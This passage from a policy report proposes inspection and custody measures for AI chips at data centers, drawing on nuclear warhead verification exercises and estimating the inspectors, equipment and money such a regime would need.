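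The British played the inspectors from Luvania and the Norwegians played the hosts, so each team saw the problem from the other's side. The inspectors visited a mock-up weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 to familiarize themselves with it, and returned for the main exercise in June 2009. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental verification organisation, observed.

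The hosts used managed access, letting the inspectors into sensitive areas under agreed restrictions. Before entering, inspectors showed identification, handed over their phones and watches, and went through a metal detector. The hosts covered sensitive objects, marked areas as off limits and escorted the inspectors. They also supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and their own staff attached the seals and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The hosts numbered the inspectors' notepads and read the notes before releasing them.

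The inspectors could use their own computers only in a separate office outside the secure area. They mixed glitter into an adhesive and put it on the hosts' seals, so each seal had a random pattern the hosts couldn't copy. Later they compared the patterns by flicking between old and new photographs.

The two sides checked a closed container with an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the result passes. Theirs consisted of a gamma-ray detector and a box of ordinary electronic components. It lit a green lamp if the declared material was present and a red one if it wasn't, then deleted the data. Each country built a prototype from the same design. The inspectors could ask the hosts to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After use, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

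The information barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it. Both teams ended with high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what their report calls "obvious weaknesses". Some of these were practical:

- Seals peeled off painted walls, and some were in places that were hard to photograph.
- The inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction.
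- The hosts had too few staff, so some inspectors had a chance to take measurements unsupervised.
- Covers hid tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement, and inspectors couldn't seal those tools or rule out that a cover concealed a container for diverted material.

More fundamentally, no measurement could prove that the object was an Odin bomb. The inspectors tracked the container carefully but had to rely partly on the hosts' documents for what was in it. The teams also only pretended to authenticate and certify the host-supplied equipment, so the exercise left out the hardest part of dealing with it.

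In December 2010 the teams swapped roles and met at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the hosts were told to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help. They withheld the building plans, described the building ambiguously and would not discuss how the containers were made. Safety rules cut the inspectors' time further. As a result, the inspectors couldn't identify possible diversion routes or judge whether a seal on the container would be effective.

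Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit and ask why each piece of information is secret. Details of a building's security arrangements, for example, might be safe to share with inspectors if the host changed those arrangements afterwards. Improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily.

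By 2015 the information barrier could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but its developers still called it a research tool. They had written the software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

Other exercises had similar difficulties. In a US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, two fictional nuclear powers negotiated the measuring and custody equipment before a visit (Hauck and Russell, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, 2016). According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed how easy it was to disrupt the participants' confidence in the process. In March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research tried an easier task at a former military site in Switzerland. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues report that inspectors,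 accompanied by the hosts, used radiation measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear.

AI chips are easier to inspect than warheads in one important way. A warhead's design is secret, but an AI chip's manufacturer sells the same model to many customers, so inspectors can buy one and study it. The operator's secrets are in the data on the chips and in how it uses the chips, so it can let inspectors examine a chip closely as long as they can't read the data.

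### Buddy tags: counting items without tracking them

Attaching a tag to every warhead would let inspectors recognize individual warheads and learn how they move between sites. Sandia National Laboratories proposed the buddy tag to avoid this. The tag is a separate box that the host keeps near the warhead or in a storeroom on the same site. Each side gets one tag per permitted item, and any tag can go with any item.

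During an inspection, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The inspectorate names a site at short notice, and all movement of items and tags in or out stops.
2. The host switches on its tags within a short, fixed time. A motion sensor in each tag then records whether anyone moves it.
3. Inspectors arrive, check that the tags are genuine and unmoved, and count them.
4. They count the items. If there are more items than tags, the host has broken the limit.

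The motion sensor prevents the host from fetching spare tags from another site after the announcement. It has to detect a careful move without reacting to passing traffic. Jordan, in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, describes tests of a prototype that could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity. It could tell this signal apart from the vibrations of a 27-tonne truck crossing a speed bump about a metre away, and of a locomotive passing at 72 kilometres an hour less than four metres away.

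In theory, a tag could cover 10 kilometres in 5.6 hours by accelerating at that rate for half the journey and slowing at the same rate for the other half. Jordan judged that not even a state could move a tag so smoothly. But these were the developer's own tests, and nobody had yet tried to defeat the complete device.

DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, describe a modern buddy tag built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The tag was designed to raise an alarm if someone moved it more than a metre and to ignore moves of less than 75 centimetres, though the team calls these limits arbitrary. Its batteries last more than a day. *Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) covers the team's tests of a prototype under "noisy" conditions, and *Verifying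 Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* covers indoor and outdoor tests of a later motion sensor.

DeLand and colleagues give no error rates and say that the tag needs more testing. One of their reviewers warned that a host might move a tag slightly, rotate it and move it again, so that the recorded movements cancelled out. Another suggestion was a satellite navigation receiver instead, costing less than $20. A receiver accurate to a few metres could show that a tag hadn't come from another site, although a state could probably fake the satellite signals.

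For AI chips, each tag would most naturally be paired with a whole rack. The prototype's sensor costs several thousand dollars, and its enclosure costs about as much. At an assumed $6,000 per tag, tagging 1,389 racks would cost $8.3 million, about 0.15% of the price of the racks. Tagging every chip instead would cost $600 million. With tagged racks, a state could accept a limit on its total number of racks without declaring how many were at each site. States might find this attractive for military data centers.

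However, buddy tags would do little to detect the theft of 103 chips. A rack with two trays missing would still count as one rack, and so might a rack full of dummies. DeLand and colleagues acknowledge that mock-up warheads pose the same problem. The operator could also move a rack and its tag together to a secret building, and without a declaration for each site, inspectors wouldn't know either was missing. Buddy tags can help enforce a limit on racks at the sites inspectors can visit, but custody of particular chips requires an item list.

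### Hashing the item list

An operator can commit itself to an item list without showing it, by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any record into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same string. For each chip $i$, the operator would calculate

$$h_i = H(\text{identifier}_i \,\|\, \text{position}_i \,\|\, \text{status}_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

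Here $H$ is the hash function, the double bars mean joining the entries together, and $r_i$ is a long random number that the operator keeps secret. Without this number, inspectors could recover the list by guessing. If they knew the serial numbers of the 105,000 chips the manufacturer delivered, they would have only about 10 billion combinations of serial number and position to try, and a fast processor could hash all of them in seconds.

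The operator sends the hashes to the inspectorate before the inventory. Inspectors then choose entries at random, and the operator reveals those entries and their random numbers. The inspectors recalculate the hashes to check the operator hasn't changed the entries, then go to look at the chips. They can also pick a chip on the floor and ask for its entry. For a 90% chance of finding one of 103 missing chips, inspectors need to see about 2,200 entries, which leaves 98% of the list secret. With a new random sample every 90 days, they would have seen the entries for about 36% of the positions after five years.

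The two sides also have to trust the hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead declaration system that combines American and Russian hash functions, partly for political reasons. The United States and China could do the same with their own national standards. If they put the two hashes side by side, a cheat would have to break both functions at once to change an entry, but a weakness in either function might reveal the entry.

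Hashing the list prevents inspectors from checking all of it for duplicates or against the manufacturer's sales records. A jointly built computer could restore most of this ability by working like an information barrier. It would read the full list inside the building, check it against the hashes, run the comparisons and show only "pass" or "fail". Inspectors would have to authenticate that computer, and they would not know from a "fail" which entries to investigate.

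For an ordinary commercial site, the item list may not be secret enough to justify hashing it. Giving the list to the inspectorate in confidence would be simpler and would allow better checks. Hashing seems more useful for military sites, or if the operator expects the inspectorate to leak the list.

### What privacy costs the inspectors

The same exchange between privacy and assurance applies to the rest of the equipment. The following measures are proposals for the illustrative site.

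| Privacy measure | What it protects | What inspectors lose | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted camera views | Screens, customers' names, details of repairs | Sight of anything that happens in the masked area | Weight sensors or counts for that area |
| Pictures stored on site | Everything the cameras record | Early warning, and all the pictures if access ends | Send out hashes and alarms every day |
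| Reader without network access | Data on the servers | Immediate results at headquarters | Send out a signed summary over a one-way link |
| Escorts and covers | Whatever inspectors might see or overhear | Surprise, and a view behind the covers | Keep cages sealed and watch the exits while the host prepares |

In the UK–Norway exercise, the hosts allowed cameras only where they would see nothing sensitive, such as ceilings and unused doors. Cameras at a data center need a much better view. The operator should first try to remove secrets from view rather than mask them, for example by taking customers' names off the cages and turning screens away from the repair benches. If the parties still need masks, inspectors should repeat the dummy-tray test with the masks switched on.

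**On-site storage.** The 455,000 images a day from the illustrative site would take up about 455 gigabytes, while their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than 15 megabytes. If the cameras sent only the hashes to headquarters, the operator could not replace a picture later without inspectors noticing. But a hash doesn't show what is in the picture, so inspectors might not review the pictures until their next visit, which could be too late to stop a banned training run on stolen chips. Review software on site could send an alarm sooner, but it would need both certification and authentication.

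A reader, the device that queries the chips' keys, needs no internet connection, and the operator can limit how much data comes back. At 64 bytes per signature, a query of all 100,008 chips returns 6.4 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so smuggling it out in the responses would take more than 400 years at one query a day.

This limit doesn't protect small secrets. A password or an encryption key could fit in a single answer, and an operator in China with American chips might suspect the manufacturer of hiding one there. Future chips could use a signature method that allows only one valid answer to each question, which would leave no room for a hidden message. The reader, or at least its memory, should stay in the building after use. Inspectors then can't examine that memory for tampering in their own laboratory, as they did with the data-processing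 module of the information barrier.

**Escorted visits.** If the operator gets two hours to switch off screens and cover equipment, it could also use that time to hide evidence of a theft. The electronic seals help because the operator can tidy the aisles without opening a cage. To avoid a staff shortage like the one in the 2009 exercise, the operator should assign separate people to escorting and technical work, with enough escorts that no inspector is ever alone.

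Even with all these measures, an operator can reveal a secret through many small disclosures. A year of work orders shows how reliable the hardware is, even though a single order reveals little. If power readings rise in all six halls at once, a rival might guess that a large training run has begun. The UK–Norway hosts faced this risk and suggested agreeing to requests only "in principle" until they had seen all of them together. An operator could likewise wait to see the full list of data feeds before giving final agreement to any of them. It could also delay or round off the readings that inspectors don't need at full precision.

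### Should confidential data ever leave the building?

Cankaya would keep all confidential data, even encrypted data, inside the monitored facility. His design checks what the chips compute, so it handles data far more sensitive than item lists. Devices called network taps would hash the traffic in and out of the servers and send the hashes to the inspecting side, while the operator would store the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the corresponding traffic into a secure computing area on site. If the traffic were missing or didn't match its hash, the operator would fail the check.

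Each side brings its own computer, both analyze the same data, and no result leaves unless they agree, so the design doesn't need a computer that both sides trust. The operator can also recalculate the hashes from the taps to check that they contain nothing else. The timing or color of the light in the outgoing fiber might still carry a hidden message, so the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, with random delays. A copy goes back to the inspectors' device, which checks that the operator hasn't changed the outgoing message.

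A small leak remains because the inspectors' computer could be programmed to block a result by giving a wrong answer. Each such fault can reveal one bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

Data kept inside can't leak from the inspectorate's offices, whereas encrypted copies abroad are safe only as long as nobody steals the key or breaks the encryption. Operators are also more likely to accept a system that keeps the data inside. Inspectors can re-examine old records as their software improves, and a cheat would have to anticipate what later versions might find.

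The main argument against it is that the operator keeps all the original evidence. If the state expels the inspectors, they are left with only hashes of recordings they can't see, much like the recordings Iran withheld from the IAEA. Cankaya's design is also still a working draft, and it depends on guards and inspections to stop anyone bypassing the taps.

Seal logs, alarms and the number of chips that answered a key query contain few commercial secrets, so the site could send these custody records to the inspectorate's headquarters every day, after rounding or delaying any that reveal too much. Pictures and full work orders could stay in the building, with a second copy under joint seals at another site in case of fire. If the state then shut inspectors out, the inspectorate would still know how many chips had answered the day before and which cages had been open, but it would have no pictures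 of who had opened them.

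## How many inspectors and how much money it would take

The daily custody records would reach headquarters automatically, but people would still have to check seals, open trays and stand at the exits. For the simplest visit, suppose the racks had their own seals and inspectors wanted a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 accelerators had been replaced with dummies. Checking the seals on 268 racks would take about 22 hours at five minutes per rack, and opening trays to identify 300 accelerators would take 150 hours at half an hour each. Four inspectors could finish within six working days.

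The starting goal for the illustrative site, a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 103 chips within 90 days, is much stricter. It requires about 2,200 identifications a quarter, or nearly 140 inspector-days. According to an IAEA publication cited by Baker, a large nuclear inventory can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or at most 140 inspector-days. The site would therefore need about as much inspection work every quarter as a very large nuclear plant needs once a year.

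### A year of work at one site

The times in this table are assumptions, and the quantities come from the layout with 174 cages and the middle case of seven tray swaps a day. Inspectors would let the operator make repairs on camera and would afterwards examine one in ten of the failed trays.

| Work | Assumption | Inspector hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Seal checks | 348 door seals, two inspectors, five minutes, four times a year | 232 |
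| Sampled identifications | 8,900 accelerators, 30 minutes each | 4,450 |
| Service openings | 245 failed trays, one hour each | 245 |
| Deliveries and retirements | 10,000 trays, ten minutes each | 1,667 |
| Image review | 333 false alarms and 1,200 randomly chosen openings, ten minutes each | 256 |
| Anomaly response | Four failed seals, 120 hours each, including a full recount of the cage | 480 |
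| Total | | 7,330 |

If an inspector works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training, this work would take about five inspectors. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Hours per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,330 | 5 |
| Goal of 1,000 chips instead of 103 | 3,300 | 2 |
| Goal of seven chips | 58,900 | 37 |
| People review all 455,000 images a day | 11,700 | 7 |
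| An inspector spends two hours at every tray swap, with 25 swaps a day | 25,300 | 16 |
| Every door seal records one false opening a year, and each leads to a full recount | 48,600 | 30 |
| Two inspectors watch the exits day and night | 24,900 | 16 |

The total depends most on the goal quantity. A goal quantity of seven chips, enough to exceed the MIRI draft treaty's cluster limit, would require about 18 times as many inspectors as a goal quantity of 1,000. The operator would also have to open more than 100,000 trays a year.

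Unreliable seals come second. A camera that clearly showed nobody at the door would let inspectors skip most of the recounts.

### Resident inspectors or visiting teams

Visiting teams of ten inspectors could do the seal checks and sampled identifications in four visits a year of about 15 working days each. The operator would have to provide enough technicians to open trays for all ten. Resident inspectors could instead spread the same work over the quarter, at about 25 trays a day. But a rolling sample gives the operator time to move genuine chips into trays that inspectors are about to open, so it works only if the cages stay sealed between checks.

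Deliveries are the main problem for visiting teams. If new chips could not be used until the next quarterly visit, they would sit idle for 45 days on average. With 20,000 arriving each year, about 2,500 would be idle at any time, worth $137 million at $4 million per rack. Written off over five years, they would cost the operator about $27 million a year, far more than a resident team would.

The layout also needs inspectors at the loading bay and staff exit at all hours. Keeping two on duty takes 17,520 hours a year, more than twice the total for all other work. The resident team would then have 16 members, about half the 30 inspectors that the INF Treaty allowed at each missile plant. Quarterly visits would suit a storeroom of unpowered chips much better, since hardly anything there would need attention between visits.

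### Equipment, labor and lost computing time

Equipment is probably the smallest of the three costs. At MIRI's prices, the enclosures would cost $6 million to $26 million. The electronic seals would cost about $1 million, and the passive seals a negligible amount. Public prices for safeguards cameras are hard to find, but at a guess of $10,000 each, 182 cameras and 20 spares would cost about $2 million.

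The IAEA's safeguards budget gives a rough guide to labor costs. In 2023 the agency had 848 safeguards staff and spent €162 million from its regular budget and €28 million from extra contributions on them and their work, or about €224,000 per person ($260,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro). Its staff averaged 17 days each in the field, 14,302 in total, presumably because many of them analyse data or maintain equipment instead of inspecting. A chip inspectorate would need such people too. If it had one person at headquarters for each of the site's 16 inspectors, the 32 staff would cost $8.3 million a year.

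Dividing the IAEA's money by its field days gives a much higher cost, about €13,300 a day. At that rate, the resident team's 3,100 days would cost $47 million a year. This is probably too high, because the IAEA's daily figure includes a large share of headquarters' costs, but it is useful as a pessimistic estimate.

The computing time lost depends on how much equipment has to stop when a technician opens a tray. If each identification stops one rack for four hours, 8,900 identifications a year would take up 0.3% of the site's computing time. The loss would be 2.4% under Baker's assumption that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. In Baker's worldwide estimate, the same interruption cost at most 0.006% of gross world product, because inspectors would examine only 0.023% of the world's chips each year, compared with 9% of the chips at the illustrative site.

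The following table adds up the costs over five years, with computing time valued at the hardware's depreciation. An operator that rents out its chips would instead lose the rental income, which should be higher than the depreciation.

| Cost over five years | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $9 million | $29 million |
| Labor | $42 million | $237 million |
| Lost computing time | $16 million | $135 million |
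| Total | $67 million | $401 million |
| Share of the racks' $5.6 billion price | 1.2% | 7.2% |

The cost of custody would therefore be within Cankaya's limit of 10% in both cases but above his ideal of 1%. With a goal of 1,000 chips, the lower estimate would fall to about $45 million, or 0.8%. But Cankaya's percentages cover a whole verification system, including the devices that monitor workloads, so custody should not use the whole allowance.

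Destructive inspections could also use up the budget quickly. MIRI warns that each inspection of a ten-rack sample would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. Ten racks cost $40 million, or 0.7% of the price of all the racks. An inspectorate could probably afford this once in the site's life, but not every year.

### Baker's worldwide estimate, updated

In 2023, Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide. He deliberately assumed a huge stock of 2.5 billion chips, which at $1,000 each would cost about as much as the world spends on research and development in a year. If a serious violation required using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detection. For comparison, Baker put the IAEA's annual work at about 25,000 seals and 140,000 inventory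 items. He stressed that the calculations were extremely rough.

The actual stock is far smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch also estimates that capacity doubles every seven months (*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, 2026). At that rate, the stock would reach about 45 million by December 2026.

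| Assumed world stock | Examinations a year if a violation takes 100,000 chips | If it takes 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion chips (Baker) | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| 15 million H100-equivalents | 340 | 3,500 |
| 45 million H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,400 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity rather than a count of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half. The last two rows therefore measure the violation in H100-equivalents as well. Epoch's estimates don't subtract retired chips, and most have an uncertainty range of roughly a factor of two.

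Even 10,400 examinations, at half an hour each, would take 650 inspector-days, less than 5% of the IAEA's field days in 2023. But checking a pooled worldwide sample is much easier than establishing whether each site still has its chips. The illustrative site has about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so its share of the pooled sample would be 58 examinations. If 103 of its chips were missing, those examinations would have about a 6% chance of detecting the loss.

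The world's stock would fill about 180 sites like this one. If every site needed its own assurance, at 8,900 examinations per site each year, inspectors would have to make 1.6 million examinations a year, about 155 times as many as in the pooled case. The increase comes from a smaller goal quantity and more frequent inventories, not from dividing the stock into sites. The pooled goal quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 4,000 Blackwell chips, about 39 times the site's goal quantity, and the site would have four inventories a year instead of one.

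The pooled calculation also leaves out the work an inspectorate has to do at a site regardless of how many chips it samples, such as watching the exit, which an inspector can do at only one data center at a time.

### Comparison with the IAEA's budget

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, which the IAEA published in 2025, allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of the agency's operational regular budget. That is about €122,000 for each of the agency's roughly 1,400 locations. The AI site would cost much more, at $8.3 million a year in labor alone, because it has thousands of tray movements a year, while many nuclear sites have little for inspectors to do between visits.

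For 180 such sites, labor would cost about $1.5 billion a year, between seven and eight times the IAEA's verification budget. The inspectorate would need about 2,900 resident inspectors and as many people at headquarters. The resident inspectors would work 560,000 days a year, 39 times the IAEA's total days in the field in 2023. Without the guards at the exits, they would still work more than 11 times the IAEA's total.

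The money needed is small compared with what the chips cost. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, according to Epoch AI. A 1% levy on those sales would have raised $1.1 billion, or $1.5 billion at an annual rate. Revenue from the levy would also grow with chip sales, whereas an inspectorate funded by governments might soon fall behind.

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Member states kept that budget at the same amount in euros for 2026 as for 2025, with no adjustment for inflation, although the agency expects its workload to grow. Nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, or €124.2 million, were still unpaid, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. A chip inspectorate in the same position might have to leave exits unwatched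 because a government had not paid.

### What would lower the cost

**Fewer and larger sites** would save the most. The two inspectors at the exits, with matching staff at headquarters, would cost about $29 million over five years. This is 0.5% of the price of the racks at the illustrative site, but 5% at a site a tenth the size. Splitting the world's chips among 1,800 small sites would require about 20,000 inspectors at the exits instead of 2,000, though the number of sampled identifications would not increase if the goal for each site stayed at 103 chips. An agreement could set a minimum size for sites with running chips and move smaller clusters into shared buildings.

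Remote reading would save little labor at a site with resident inspectors. Checking all 348 door seals by hand takes only 232 hours a year, and inspectors would still have to look at the hinges and walls. The main benefits of remote reading are that faults are detected faster and one office can review images from several sites. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and to handle more sites, but people would still have to search toolboxes.

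With standard racks, every site could use the same tools and procedures. Manufacturers could also put each accelerator's marking where an inspector could read it without a technician removing the cold plate. If that cut the time to identify each accelerator from 30 minutes to 10, the site would save nearly 3,000 inspector hours a year, the work of about two people. The racks would also be out of use for less time.

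Such features are cheapest to add early in the design. Whitlock cites Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant as an early example. From the late 1980s, the IAEA worked with the operator, the Japanese authorities and researchers on monitoring and sampling systems while the plant was being planned and built. Some of the equipment served both the operator and the inspectors, though developing such equipment can take considerable time and money.

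Whitlock also describes how the owner of a nuclear power plant could include safeguards in the tender for a new dry store. The winning supplier would offer containers with seals that inspectors could easily attach, check and replace. The buyer of an AI data center could similarly ask for cage doors with protected hinges, conduits for the seal fibers, camera mounts and a separate compartment for power supplies. Competing suppliers would have a reason to find the cheapest way to provide these features.
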